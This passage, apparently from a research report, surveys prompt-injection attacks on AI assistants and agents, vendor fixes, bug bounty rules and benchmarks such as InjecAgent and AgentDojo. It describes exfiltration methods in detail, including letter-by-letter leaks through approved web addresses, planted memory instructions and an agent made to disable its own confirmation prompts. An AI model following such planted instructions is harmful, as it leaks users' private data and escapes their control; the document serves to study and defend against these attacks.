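This closes the original leak more thoroughly than url_safe did. An address that contains a summary of someone's inbox is new, so it won't be in the index. A trusted domain no longer gives the attacker unlimited addresses, because each one must already be public.

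It is unclear when OpenAI began using the index. Rehberger linked it to the August 2025 changes, but *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, a January 2026 press report, described a public index as part of the December repair for ZombieAgent. Radware's ready-made addresses still worked in late September, so OpenAI may have introduced the index for some features before others.

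### Why public addresses can still leak data

Checking addresses individually cannot stop every leak, because the model's choice of which address to open can also leak information. If an attacker owns N web pages that are all in the index and the model opens one, the attacker learns which one it opened. This reveals up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

If there are 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each request carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it contains log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Leaking the code therefore takes four requests (19.9 ÷ 5.2, rounded up).

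| Approved pages | Bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

These are theoretical minimums, and the model would have to encode the number correctly. Spelling out the code digit by digit is easier and takes six requests. The nine addresses that got past url_safe in 2023 make 81 ordered pairs, enough to represent all 36 letters and digits, so blocking three quarters of the addresses would only have doubled the number of requests.

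Leaking longer texts this way is much slower. The original attack on Bing Chat sent a 200-character summary in a single request, while sending it through 36 fixed pages would take about 200 requests. But even a single bit could be damaging if it revealed, for example, whether someone's email mentioned a particular illness.

The attack is harder in practice because browsers keep copies of images they have already loaded, so the second "e" in a word may not produce a request. Requests can also arrive out of order. Radware solved both problems by giving each character a different address for each position, which takes 360 addresses for a block of ten characters. Radware reported a 100% success rate for an improved version but did not publish the number of attempts.

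Rehberger wrote in 2026 that his letter-by-letter method from 2023 could still work if all the addresses were in OpenAI's index, and that the paper acknowledged the problem. An established blog probably has 36 suitable pages already. Rehberger suggested stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in one session, and in 2023 he had recommended a limit on images per answer. A limit helps only if the attacker has few pages. Three requests carry about 15.5 bits with 36 pages, too few for a login code, but nearly 30 bits with 1,000 pages.

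Anthropic had a similar problem in July 2026. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that asked Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. Willison reported that Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it stopped the tool from following such links.

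### The injection still works

None of these repairs prevents prompt injection. In its post, OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through addresses, and does not guarantee that a page won't contain harmful instructions. It describes the index as one layer of protection alongside others, such as model training.

An attacker can do damage without getting any data out. Radware's researchers used a shared file to change the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was still loading images and displaying live links from web pages it had summarised. The security firm Permiso presented this mainly as a way to show users convincing fake messages in a chat window they trust. Checking addresses for private data does little to prevent that, because an attacker's image can have an ordinary public address.

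OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which was reaching ordinary accounts by July 2026, takes a similar approach by limiting the requests ChatGPT can make. According to the description Willison quotes, it helps prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration", which comes after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

Every new window that displays the model's output also needs its own protection. Rehberger thought the main practical risk to OpenAI's new defence was that some of the company's own developers might not know about it. The security firm PromptArmor had already found an unprotected display in the OpenAI tool that developers use to review their applications' conversations. An application could block a malicious image and flag the answer for inspection, but when a developer opened the log, the tool displayed the image and leaked the customer's data.

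### What moved the vendors

There is good evidence that demonstrations led Microsoft and Anthropic to make repairs. Both received a private report with a working attack, acknowledged it, and told Rehberger they had fixed or closed the issue. His old attack text stopped working on Bing Chat. Publicity may not have been necessary in either case, although Samoilenko's post was already circulating when Microsoft fixed the flaw.

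The timing of url_safe suggests more strongly that a public demo prompted the repair, but does not establish it. The flaw had gone eight months without a repair, and the check appeared no more than nine days after Rehberger published the malicious GPT. OpenAI did not say why it had acted, and any of several other things happening at the time could have contributed.

OpenAI was preparing a store for custom GPTs, which would have made it the distributor of any malicious ones, so it may have wanted a check before the store opened regardless of what Rehberger published. Business customers could also create GPTs, and Rehberger hoped a central check would eventually give them more control, but there is no public record of customers asking for one. The press was also paying attention, though SecurityWeek asked for comment after the repair had begun. The check needed a new server function and a change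 to the website, so engineers may well have started on it before 12 December, though the demonstration might still have hurried them.

Rehberger published his attack on chat histories in August 2025, and OpenAI closed the loopholes at around the same time. Publication cannot have started that work, because he mentioned in the post that url_safe had recently disappeared from the website's visible code and that changes seemed to be under way. His private reports from the previous October, Tenable's report or OpenAI's own testing might have prompted it.

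OpenAI's January 2026 post lists two OpenAI authors, invites researchers to report flaws and credits no outside report. Rehberger welcomed the accompanying paper and noted that it covered the letter-by-letter trick he had described in 2023, but he did not mention any credit to himself or Samoilenko. The overlap suggests that OpenAI may have drawn on his work, but Imperva and Radware had published the same trick, and OpenAI's engineers could have thought of it themselves.

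Publicity had a clearer effect on two other repairs. NotebookLM was still leaking 132 days after Rehberger's private report, so he published the attack. According to Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024), the Google Labs team then contacted him directly and deployed a fix. PromptArmor reported the flaw in OpenAI's log viewer on 17 November 2025 and answered several rounds of questions, but the case was closed on 4 December as "Not applicable". PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* says that OpenAI confirmed the flaw after seeing the published article, and reopened the report on 22 January 2026.

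A formal paper could have a similar effect. *Imprompter* (2024) described a way to disguise the instructions for an image leak as unreadable text, and tested it on several products, including Mistral's chatbot Le Chat. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, noted that Mistral had since restricted Markdown images. Like the blog posts, the paper included a working attack on a named product, and Wired covered it. Mistral's repair is therefore weak evidence that vendors respond differently to papers and posts.

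Bugcrowd, which screened reports for OpenAI's bug bounty programme, had closed the original report before OpenAI's staff saw it. So PromptArmor's article probably did not succeed by embarrassing OpenAI into fixing a flaw it had chosen to ignore.

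## Bug bounties and the dispute over what counted as a vulnerability

Bug bounties, such as the OpenAI program for which Bugcrowd screened submissions, pay people who report flaws within a published scope. Whether a vendor paid for a demonstration depended largely on how that scope was worded, and in 2023 vendors were still working out how to word it for prompt injection.

### From submission to payment

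A researcher submits a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. A screener checks that the product and the type of flaw are in scope, then tries the steps. If they work, the vendor's security staff rate the severity, engineers prepare a fix, and the vendor decides what to pay. The report can fail at any of these points.

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days. It asks the researcher not to disclose the flaw until it has a fix or a "sufficient mitigation", and then agrees a date for publication. It generally assigns no CVE number to a flaw on its own servers, so repairs to ChatGPT may never appear in the public CVE catalogue. This helps explain why so much of their history is on researchers' blogs.

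Microsoft bases bounty payments on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* base them on an attack's probability and likely impact, and in early 2025 they offered between $100 and $13,337.

Prompt injection complicated every stage of this process. A screener may try the attack once and see it fail, because the model's output varies. Even if it works, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can stop the chat window from loading an image, but the model follows the planted text because of how it was trained. A vendor can then describe the problem as model behaviour and send the researcher to a feedback form.

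Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, and only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws. The most common reasons for excluding an AI flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight cases), that the model was behaving as expected (seven) and that nobody could reproduce it reliably (five).

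The same attack could be in or out of scope depending on how a policy described it. Ten companies explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, and four excluded them. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and an injection that steals someone's email is one example of such access. These numbers are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules but fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

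According to Piao and colleagues, the first policy to mention prompt injection dates from 2020, when the software company Asana added a note about it. The date is probably a mistake, because no one is known to have used the term until two years later, and the paper gives both March and June as the month.

### The scope rules of 2023

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty programme on 11 April, offering rewards of $200 to $20,000. Two days earlier, Rehberger had reported the image leak by email because the programme did not yet exist.

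The announcement left the exclusions to Bugcrowd's page, which TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes. Problems with "the content of model prompts and responses" were out of scope unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI reasoned that model safety issues are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It asked people to submit these issues through a form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

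That argument is reasonable for jailbreaks. Nearly all the examples in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* are of this kind, such as getting the model to say bad things "to you" or to pretend to run code, and none involves a stranger attacking the user. The exception for security impact, read literally, covered stolen email, but a screener had to recognise that an attack made entirely of prompts and responses could qualify.

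Microsoft distinguished more directly between the attacker and the victim. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023), it said that adding text to a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a completely different task. A report is out of scope if only the attacker sees the result, and the severity rises if other people see it or it affects decisions about them. Microsoft called the flaw "command injection", partly because the hostile input could be an image.

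In October, Microsoft (2023) opened a bug bounty programme for Bing Chat and related products, with rewards of up to $15,000. It said the programme grew out of investments and lessons from the previous few months, including an invitation-only research challenge, but did not name any particular attack.

Google (2023) published its own table the same month. The company accepted reports of injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or belongings, and of injections into tools whose output was used to make decisions directly affecting victims. Jailbreaks in a user's own session and hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) were out of scope. The table did not specifically list injections that only read and leak data, but a general clause covered any flaw that met the programme's ordinary standards. Google had already fixed a leak of this kind in Bard, so it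 probably didn't mean to exclude such injections.

A later version of Microsoft's severity table is one of the clearest records of informal work reaching a vendor's rules. By November 2024, Microsoft was using the name "prompt injection" and rated an attack critical if it could steal another user's data or act for them without any click, and important if the victim had to click. Beside the definition, Microsoft cited "Greshake et al. 2023", a formal paper, and "Rehberger 2023", the work of a blogger who had published no paper on the subject by then. The citations don't show whether either source shaped the severity levels, but Microsoft evidently considered both useful for explaining the flaw to people filing reports.

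### What the programmes paid for by 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty program, this one for safety problems that don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information. The program still excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. Three years earlier, OpenAI had argued that model safety issues did not suit a bounty. The announcement does not mention any demonstration as a reason for the change.

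| Vendor | Prompt injection accepted in 2023 | Main exclusions in 2023 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | With a directly verifiable security impact | Jailbreaks and hallucinations | March 2026: hijacking of a victim's agent, if it works at least half the time |
| Google | If it changes a victim's account or affects decisions about them | Jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session | October 2025: attacks that change a victim's data or leak it |
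| Microsoft | If it affects someone besides the attacker | Effects on the attacker alone | May 2026: the same test, with leaks of hidden instructions also excluded |

OpenAI's new rule requires an attack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This gives screeners a way to handle variable results, but the threshold is high. The YouTube attack that worked for Piltch about 20% of the time would not qualify, even though an attack with that success rate would hijack about 200 of every 1,000 agents exposed to it.

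The announcement also doesn't specify how many times an attack must be tested. A short test could therefore give the wrong result. In ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times and meeting the threshold, while one with a true success rate of 60% has about a one-in-six chance of missing it.

SecurityWeek reports that the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible flaws. Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and up to $15,000 for leaking sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's examples: an indirect injection that unlocks someone's front door through Google Home, and one that emails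 the attacker a summary of the victim's mail.

By May 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offered up to $30,000, but no more than $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. A critical flaw classed as information disclosure could earn $12,000. Microsoft pays the highest award that a report qualifies for, so researchers have a reason to emphasise the stolen data over the injection. The programme generally doesn't pay for types of flaw that Microsoft is already working to reduce broadly, which could exclude a new attack that uses a familiar method.

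That programme covers the consumer version of Copilot. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft also offered bounties for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant with access to work email and documents, but only to participants in one hacking event. Reports outside these scopes could still qualify under a general award policy.

Google had argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks might be impossible. Piao and colleagues note that Anthropic instead expanded its bounty to reward people who found ways around its model's safeguards, on the theory that attention would improve those safeguards. Both positions make sense, because Anthropic was paying for information about its defences and did not need every report to lead to a specific fix.

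### Writer and a disagreement about the facts

Writer sold businesses an AI writing assistant that could use uploaded documents and web pages as sources. In November 2023 PromptArmor and Kai Greshake used white text on a white web page to make the assistant leak an uploaded file through an image. Writer's chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but these included CloudFront, an Amazon service where anyone can rent space. The test file contained invented social security numbers, salaries and revenue figures.

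According to the timeline in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023), the researchers sent videos to Writer's security team and chief technology officer on 29 November. Writer asked for more detail that day and received it, and the researchers later sent a new video with a voiceover. On 5 December, Writer replied that it saw no security issue because "real customer accounts do not have access to any website".

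Writer was therefore not claiming that prompt injection was harmless or outside its responsibility. This attack could not have reached customers if their accounts had been unable to read web pages. PromptArmor replied the same day, saying that paid accounts had the same flaw and warning that it was preparing a post. It received no further reply and published the post on 15 December.

Willison (2023), in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection*, thought the refusal illustrated how hard people find it to understand the attack, even when it is explained clearly. He noted on 18 December that the leak appeared fixed, and PromptArmor heard the next day that images and clickable links could no longer be used to exfiltrate data.

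Publication probably prompted the repair, since the repair came three days after the post and followed ten days of silence. But Writer gave no explanation in the timeline, and its engineers may have started work after PromptArmor corrected the point about paid accounts. The researchers also had no common standard to point to. They noted in their post that Google had promptly repaired a similar leak in Bard, while OpenAI had called the one in ChatGPT a "won't fix".

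### ChatGPT's memory and a more complete attack

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature that kept facts about a user between conversations. That May, Rehberger showed that a document, image or web page could add false entries to this memory. In one demonstration, ChatGPT recorded that its user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue, Ars Technica reported that September. This fit the 2023 rules, since a false memory is a kind of model output and he had not yet shown that one could be used to steal anything. Users could also review and delete their saved memories. But this reasoning was weak because a planted memory could contain instructions as well as facts, and these could affect later conversations.

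Rehberger then built an attack that did this in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. A malicious web page planted a memory with instructions to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to his server through an image. The attack continued in new conversations, long after the user had left the page. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI had not added its check on image addresses to that app.

OpenAI closed that route in September 2024, which stopped the leak, but untrusted content could still write to the memory. Rehberger published the full attack only after the fix, so publicity about it can't have prompted the fix, although his May post had already made the memory flaw public. OpenAI most likely acted because the second demonstration showed the security impact that the rules required. Microsoft had likewise opened a case on Microsoft 365 Copilot that year only after Rehberger sent it a complete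 attack.

### Slack AI and a public channel

Slack AI answered questions by searching a company's messages, including those in public channels the user had never joined. In August 2024 PromptArmor created a public channel with one member and posted an instruction there. Another user, who had stored a password-like key in a private channel, asked Slack AI for it. The assistant retrieved both the key and the instruction, and produced a fake error message with a link to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

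The answer cited only the private channel, so the victim had little chance of tracing the attack. However, the attacker had to be able to post in the company's Slack, and the victim had to click.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* records that Slack received the report on 14 August, asked two rounds of questions and called the evidence insufficient on 19 August. Slack had noticed that the information requested in the first video was in a public channel, which any member could read, and wrote that "this is intended behavior". That was true of public channels but did not address the private key. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand a new kind of flaw.

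PromptArmor published anyway, because on 14 August Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files as well as messages. The company reasoned that an outsider without a Slack account could now plant instructions in a PDF, though it had finished testing before the change and had not tried the attack. Administrators could turn the file feature off, but they would have had no reason to unless they knew about the risk.

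Within days, Slack told the press that it had investigated the report and deployed a patch. It said the attack was possible only in limited circumstances, by someone with an account in the same workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack had already rejected the report when it was submitted privately, so publication is the best explanation for its change of mind.

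### Publication as pressure

Slack and Writer both acted after a report was refused and then described in a public post. A later case suggests that such refusals don't always represent the vendor's considered view. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a leak in which Notion's assistant inserted a malicious image into a document before the user had approved the edit. HackerOne, which screened Notion's reports, closed this one as "Not Applicable" on 29 December 2025. PromptArmor published on 7 January, and Notion's staff contacted it that day and had a fix running by that night. They told PromptArmor that HackerOne had handled the report before it reached them. Publishing got the problem past HackerOne to Notion, but a direct email to Notion's engineers might have done the same without exposing anyone.

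Rehberger increased the pressure in August 2025 by publishing roughly a post a day under the title "Month of AI Bugs". Security researchers had run similar month-long series since 2006, when H. D. Moore released a browser flaw every day in July. Rehberger concentrated on coding agents, which read untrusted files and can run commands on a developer's computer.

The series included both repaired and unrepaired flaws. Planted text could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file so that it no longer asked before running commands. Rehberger had reported this in June, and Microsoft included a fix in its August updates. He had reported flaws in Devin, Cognition's coding agent, in April, and published them after more than 120 days without confirmation of a fix. The collection made it harder to dismiss each flaw as one company's mistake, but private reports had already led to some of the fixes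 that the series announced.

The main objection to publishing before a fix is that it exposes users who had no say in the decision. This is a serious concern with prompt injection because an attacker may only need to copy a paragraph. PromptArmor's post on Writer showed the planted text, and the leak remained open for up to three days afterwards. PromptArmor also waited only 16 days before publishing on Writer and about a week on Slack, whereas security researchers commonly allow 90 days.

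This objection is weaker when the vendor has refused the report, because waiting longer protects nobody if no fix is coming. Publication at least lets customers know to stop uploading sensitive files. But a researcher can often warn them without publishing the text of a working attack. Rehberger did this with the Zapier attack in 2023. He at first released only a screenshot, and Zapier still added its confirmation step.

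Bounty rules can discourage researchers from publishing a flaw even after the vendor turns down their report. OpenAI's 2023 programme barred researchers from disclosing what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted", because the public should know about risks that a vendor chooses not to fix. Under its milder 2025 policy, OpenAI promises to work out a publication date but sets no deadline for the repair. Microsoft generally doesn't pay for flaws that are already public, so a researcher who gets tired of waiting and publishes may lose the award.

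### Legal protection and shared reports

Testing a live assistant can break its terms of service. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of lawsuits and account bans discouraged independent research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not be the only ones selecting their evaluators.

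Some bounties already include part of this. Microsoft's programme has a legal safe harbour, and Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 18% of policies that didn't mention AI and in more than twice that share of policies that did. But a company can only make promises on its own behalf, and attacks on agents often involve several companies. OpenAI, for example, requires anyone testing an agent's connections to outside services to obey those services' terms as well.

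*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of them, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it might affect. Longpre and colleagues chose the word "flaw" to include harmful model behaviour that a security team might not call a vulnerability.

A shared reporting system would have suited the image leak, which Rehberger had to report to each vendor separately. But a report sent to dozens of companies is harder to keep secret, and the slowest company might delay publication for everyone.

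The proposals would have helped less with the three disputed reports. None of the published accounts describes a legal threat or a banned account. A broader scope might have kept the first report about ChatGPT's memory open, and Slack might have understood sooner which data was private if the report had used a standard form. The company Writer had the relevant facts by 5 December, and a standard form would not have obliged it to answer.

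## How researchers used the demonstrations

Researchers who studied prompt injection in 2023 had little peer-reviewed work to build on. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, searched Google Scholar for papers from May 2022 to September 2023 and found 123 that treated the attack as a security threat, the vast majority of them preprints. Much of the other information was on blogs, forums and social media, so they searched there too, including Jailbreak Chat and two Reddit forums, and had to decide which screenshots to believe.

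### Checking the screenshots

Rossi and colleagues first looked for several sources that made the same claim and had credible screenshots, then tried the attack themselves on ChatGPT and GPT-3. An attack had to pass only one of these checks to enter their catalogue, and they left out many that had only one source. They could not require a successful test because vendors were patching so quickly that an attack might work in May and fail by September.

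Counting sources is a weak check on its own, since ten people can repost one screenshot, but it was the only check Rossi and colleagues had for indirect injection. They tested none of the four indirect variants in their catalogue because they reasoned that a test could mean leaving hostile text on a public page or tricking somebody into pasting it. A limited test was possible, since the team that attacked Bing Chat had avoided this problem by opening files on their own computers.

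Rossi and colleagues cite only a web link for six of the catalogue's 17 variants, a link and a paper for four, a news story for one, and only papers for the other six. Some of the variants sourced only to papers also began informally. For example, Rossi and colleagues cite a paper by Perez and Ribeiro for goal hijacking, which Goodside had tweeted two months before that paper. They cite Greshake and colleagues for the attack in which a victim copies and pastes a hostile prompt, but Greshake and colleagues had pointed to an earlier informal exploit. The source list therefore understates how much the catalogue draws on informal demonstrations, although Rossi and colleagues do credit Goodside and Preamble in a short history of prompt injection.

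Eleven of the 17 variants are jailbreaks by Willison's definition. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who used to explain at bedtime how to hot-wire a car. Rossi and colleagues found far more direct attacks than indirect ones and thought this was because direct attacks are easy to test and show to others. The catalogue was drawn from screenshots, so it is biased toward attacks that are easy to show and is of little use to a developer whose agent reads email.

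### Forum posts and games as data

Other researchers collected jailbreaks in bulk. *Do Anything Now* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) examines prompts that circulated in online communities. Its title comes from a popular prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes a similar study by Liu and colleagues, who sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns. The prompts consistently got around ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios.

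*Don't Listen To Me* (2024), by Yu and colleagues, also starts from existing prompts. The researchers then watched 92 people of varied backgrounds try to write jailbreaks, and people with no computing training succeeded. They also built a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically. Studies like these used the posts as data, which links the research to the demonstrations more firmly than a citation would.

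Two groups of researchers had people write new attacks instead of collecting old ones. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports on a contest in which more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. Schulhoff and the other organisers thought existing work was limited to small case studies and qualitative analysis. The contest had ten levels, each with its own obstacles, and the goal was almost always to make the model print a fixed phrase saying it had been hacked.

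A fixed phrase makes success easy to score, but Inie and colleagues wonder whether the phrase also influenced how people attacked. Someone who only has to make a model print a phrase doesn't need to hide anything from a victim or get data out of an application, which were the hard parts of Rehberger's attacks.

*Tensor Trust* (2023) describes a web game that also avoids subjective scoring. Each player protects an account with an access code and a set of instructions to the model. Other players see neither, and the game inserts their text between the defender's instructions. They can trick the model into granting access directly, or get it to reveal the code and then enter it. The researchers also tried several of the players' strategies on real applications, where they made attacks easier to construct even though the setting was quite different.

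The game also recorded what each attacker had already seen. This record is usually missing on Twitter, so when two similar prompts appear there, nobody can be sure that the second writer had read the first. Players could read every attack made against their own account, so that they could repair their defences and, as the designers expected, reuse the attacks that had worked. The public feed showed only account names and amounts stolen. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) uses the records of what players had seen to study copying.

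### What the attackers said

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The participants worked at places including Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. The researchers tagged more than 2,000 passages in about 27 hours of recordings and sorted the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

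Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody did it openly. One wanted to warn developers about prompt injection because, without a fix, "there are some applications that you shouldn't build". Participants didn't agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and four called it prompt injection.

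Participants learned from each other on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and were careful about giving credit. One estimated the core of the community at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Few kept proper records of their prompts or results, though many felt they should, which helps explain why demonstrations at the time rarely included a success rate.

The best evidence of influence comes from a professional red teamer whose team first attacked models with a methodical framework from academic research. When the team moved on to systems that produced text instead of a number, they started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Inie and colleagues also report that model developers came to use a few prolific posters' accounts and repositories as resources.

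This is one anonymous account, and a sample that begins with the most active posters will tend to include people who value posting. The interviews also predate Bing Chat and ChatGPT's plugins, so they are mostly about jailbreaks. One participant mentioned Goodside's observation that the usual injections didn't seem to work on a model from Anthropic, and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022.

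### What the makers of test datasets said

Three years later, for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build and use test datasets about why they do it. They identified 107 suitable people through Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two public collections of datasets and code, and invited 76 of them. Of the 22 who agreed, 12 had created a dataset and 10 had reused one. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students.

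A common motivation was seeing people get around a model's safeguards online. One participant became interested after Reddit users shared detailed answers from ChatGPT about robbery. Another found an anonymous forum where people discussed how to "tame" a human-like chatbot, and the participant's team turned the discussions into a dataset. Both participants said these informal posts led to their research.

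Other participants had different reasons, such as the requirements of the EU's AI Act or a competition at an academic conference. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues don't say how many gave each reason. They also excluded work on security exploits when recruiting, so their interviews are about harmful answers and can't show what led researchers to study agent hijacking.

One participant with a background in machine learning was unenthusiastic about research that consisted of rewriting prompts, because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". If that view was widespread, it may help explain why bloggers wrote so many of the early attacks. Bloggers could publish an attack just by showing that it made a product fail, without the new method an academic needed.

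### Where fifteen attacks first appeared

Brodt and colleagues' table of attacks and studies allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of publication. Judging by the source cited for each, seven of its 15 entries for 2023 and 2024 first appeared as blog posts, six as papers and two as news stories.

Brodt and colleagues cite Rehberger's December 2024 paper *Trust No AI* for his attack on ChatGPT's memory, but they date the attack to September of that year, when he published it on his blog. Counting it as a post rather than a paper, the attacks first appeared in eight posts, five papers and two news stories.

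| First published as | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or talk | 8 | Image leak from Bing Chat; hidden text in pictures shown to GPT-4V; data theft from Slack AI; data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot; false memories in ChatGPT; remote control of ChatGPT; malware through Claude Computer Use; account takeover in DeepSeek |
| Paper | 5 | Greshake and colleagues' attacks; jailbreaks drawn in text characters; a worm that spreads between email assistants; a jailbroken application that alters its own database; an injection that spreads between agents |
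| News story | 2 | A cryptocurrency agent talked out of $47,000; hidden text that misled ChatGPT's search |

The entry for Greshake and colleagues could be counted as either a paper or a post. Brodt and colleagues date it to February 2023, when the preprint appeared, and name Bing Chat as a target, but the attack on Bing first appeared later, in an online demonstration. Counting the demonstration instead of the preprint would bring the totals to nine posts and four papers.

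Informal work therefore leads on either count, but only because of Rehberger, who is responsible for six of the eight posts. Without those, papers would lead five to two. Brodt and colleagues also chose which incidents were prominent enough to include, and two of the five papers come from co-author Ben Nassi's research group. But they left out most of the 2023 plugin demonstrations, which would have increased the informal count.

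The later entries depend less on Rehberger. Brodt and colleagues list 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026 and cite a paper for only one of them. Six of the others are Rehberger's, and nearly all the rest come from security companies. These companies had a commercial reason to publicise their findings and did not have to wait for a conference to accept them.

The posts and papers also differ in their targets. All eight posts from 2023 and 2024 are about a named product, such as Slack AI or Microsoft 365 Copilot, while three of the five papers are about a type of application, such as email assistants in general. This broader focus allowed researchers to use the worm to study how an injection copies itself from one assistant to the next. A blogger could hardly have tried that on a live email service without infecting strangers.

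### Measuring attacks on agents

Papers also measured how often attacks on agents succeed. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *InjecAgent*, which they describe as the first benchmark for indirect injection against agents with tools. They combined 17 user requests with 62 malicious instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. GPT-4 drafted the cases, and the researchers corrected them because about 30% of the malicious instructions lacked a detail the agent needed to carry them out.

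The researchers ran every case twice. The second time, they put a capitalised order to disregard earlier instructions in front of the malicious one.

| Agent | Success rate, plain instruction | Success rate, with the added order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given tools through a prompt | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, trained to use tools | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Claude 2 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.9% | 88.2% |

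The added instruction nearly doubled the attack's success against the first version of GPT-4 but made it less likely to work on Claude 2. A blogger who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Zhan and colleagues also split data theft into two steps. The prompted GPT-4 agent fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and, once it had the data, sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time, for an overall rate of 31.9%. The agent was therefore weakest at the second step, where a developer might rely on it to notice suspicious outgoing mail. The researchers also found that attacks worked better in places where any text would look normal, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow fields like the name of a calendar event.

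These rates have limitations. The tool's response contained only the attacker's instruction where a review or note should have been. A real attacker might bury the instruction in ordinary text. The researchers also excluded outputs that made no sense, and each test covered a single exchange.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed some of these limits. Its agents must choose their own tools and may need up to 18 tool calls to finish a task. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 malicious ones across the simulated workspace, Slack, travel service and bank. Pairing every user task with every malicious task in the same setting gives 629 security tests.

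AgentDojo scores each test with a program that checks the state of the simulated world afterwards, such as whether money has moved. Some earlier benchmarks used another LLM as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. AgentDojo also records whether the agent finished the user's own task, so that a model doesn't appear secure just because it can't complete tasks.

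The main attack was a message saying that the malicious task had to come first. It succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time when it used no names, and 47.7% when it correctly named both the user and the model. Getting the user's name wrong cut the rate to 23.2%. The setting mattered even more, with the rate reaching 92% in the Slack tests, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. One malicious travel task never succeeded because it required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal information, and the agent often did only one of them.

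More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instruction and failed, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence. AgentDojo's developers meant other people to add new attacks and defences, as CAISI later did. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers.

### What the benchmarks took from the posts

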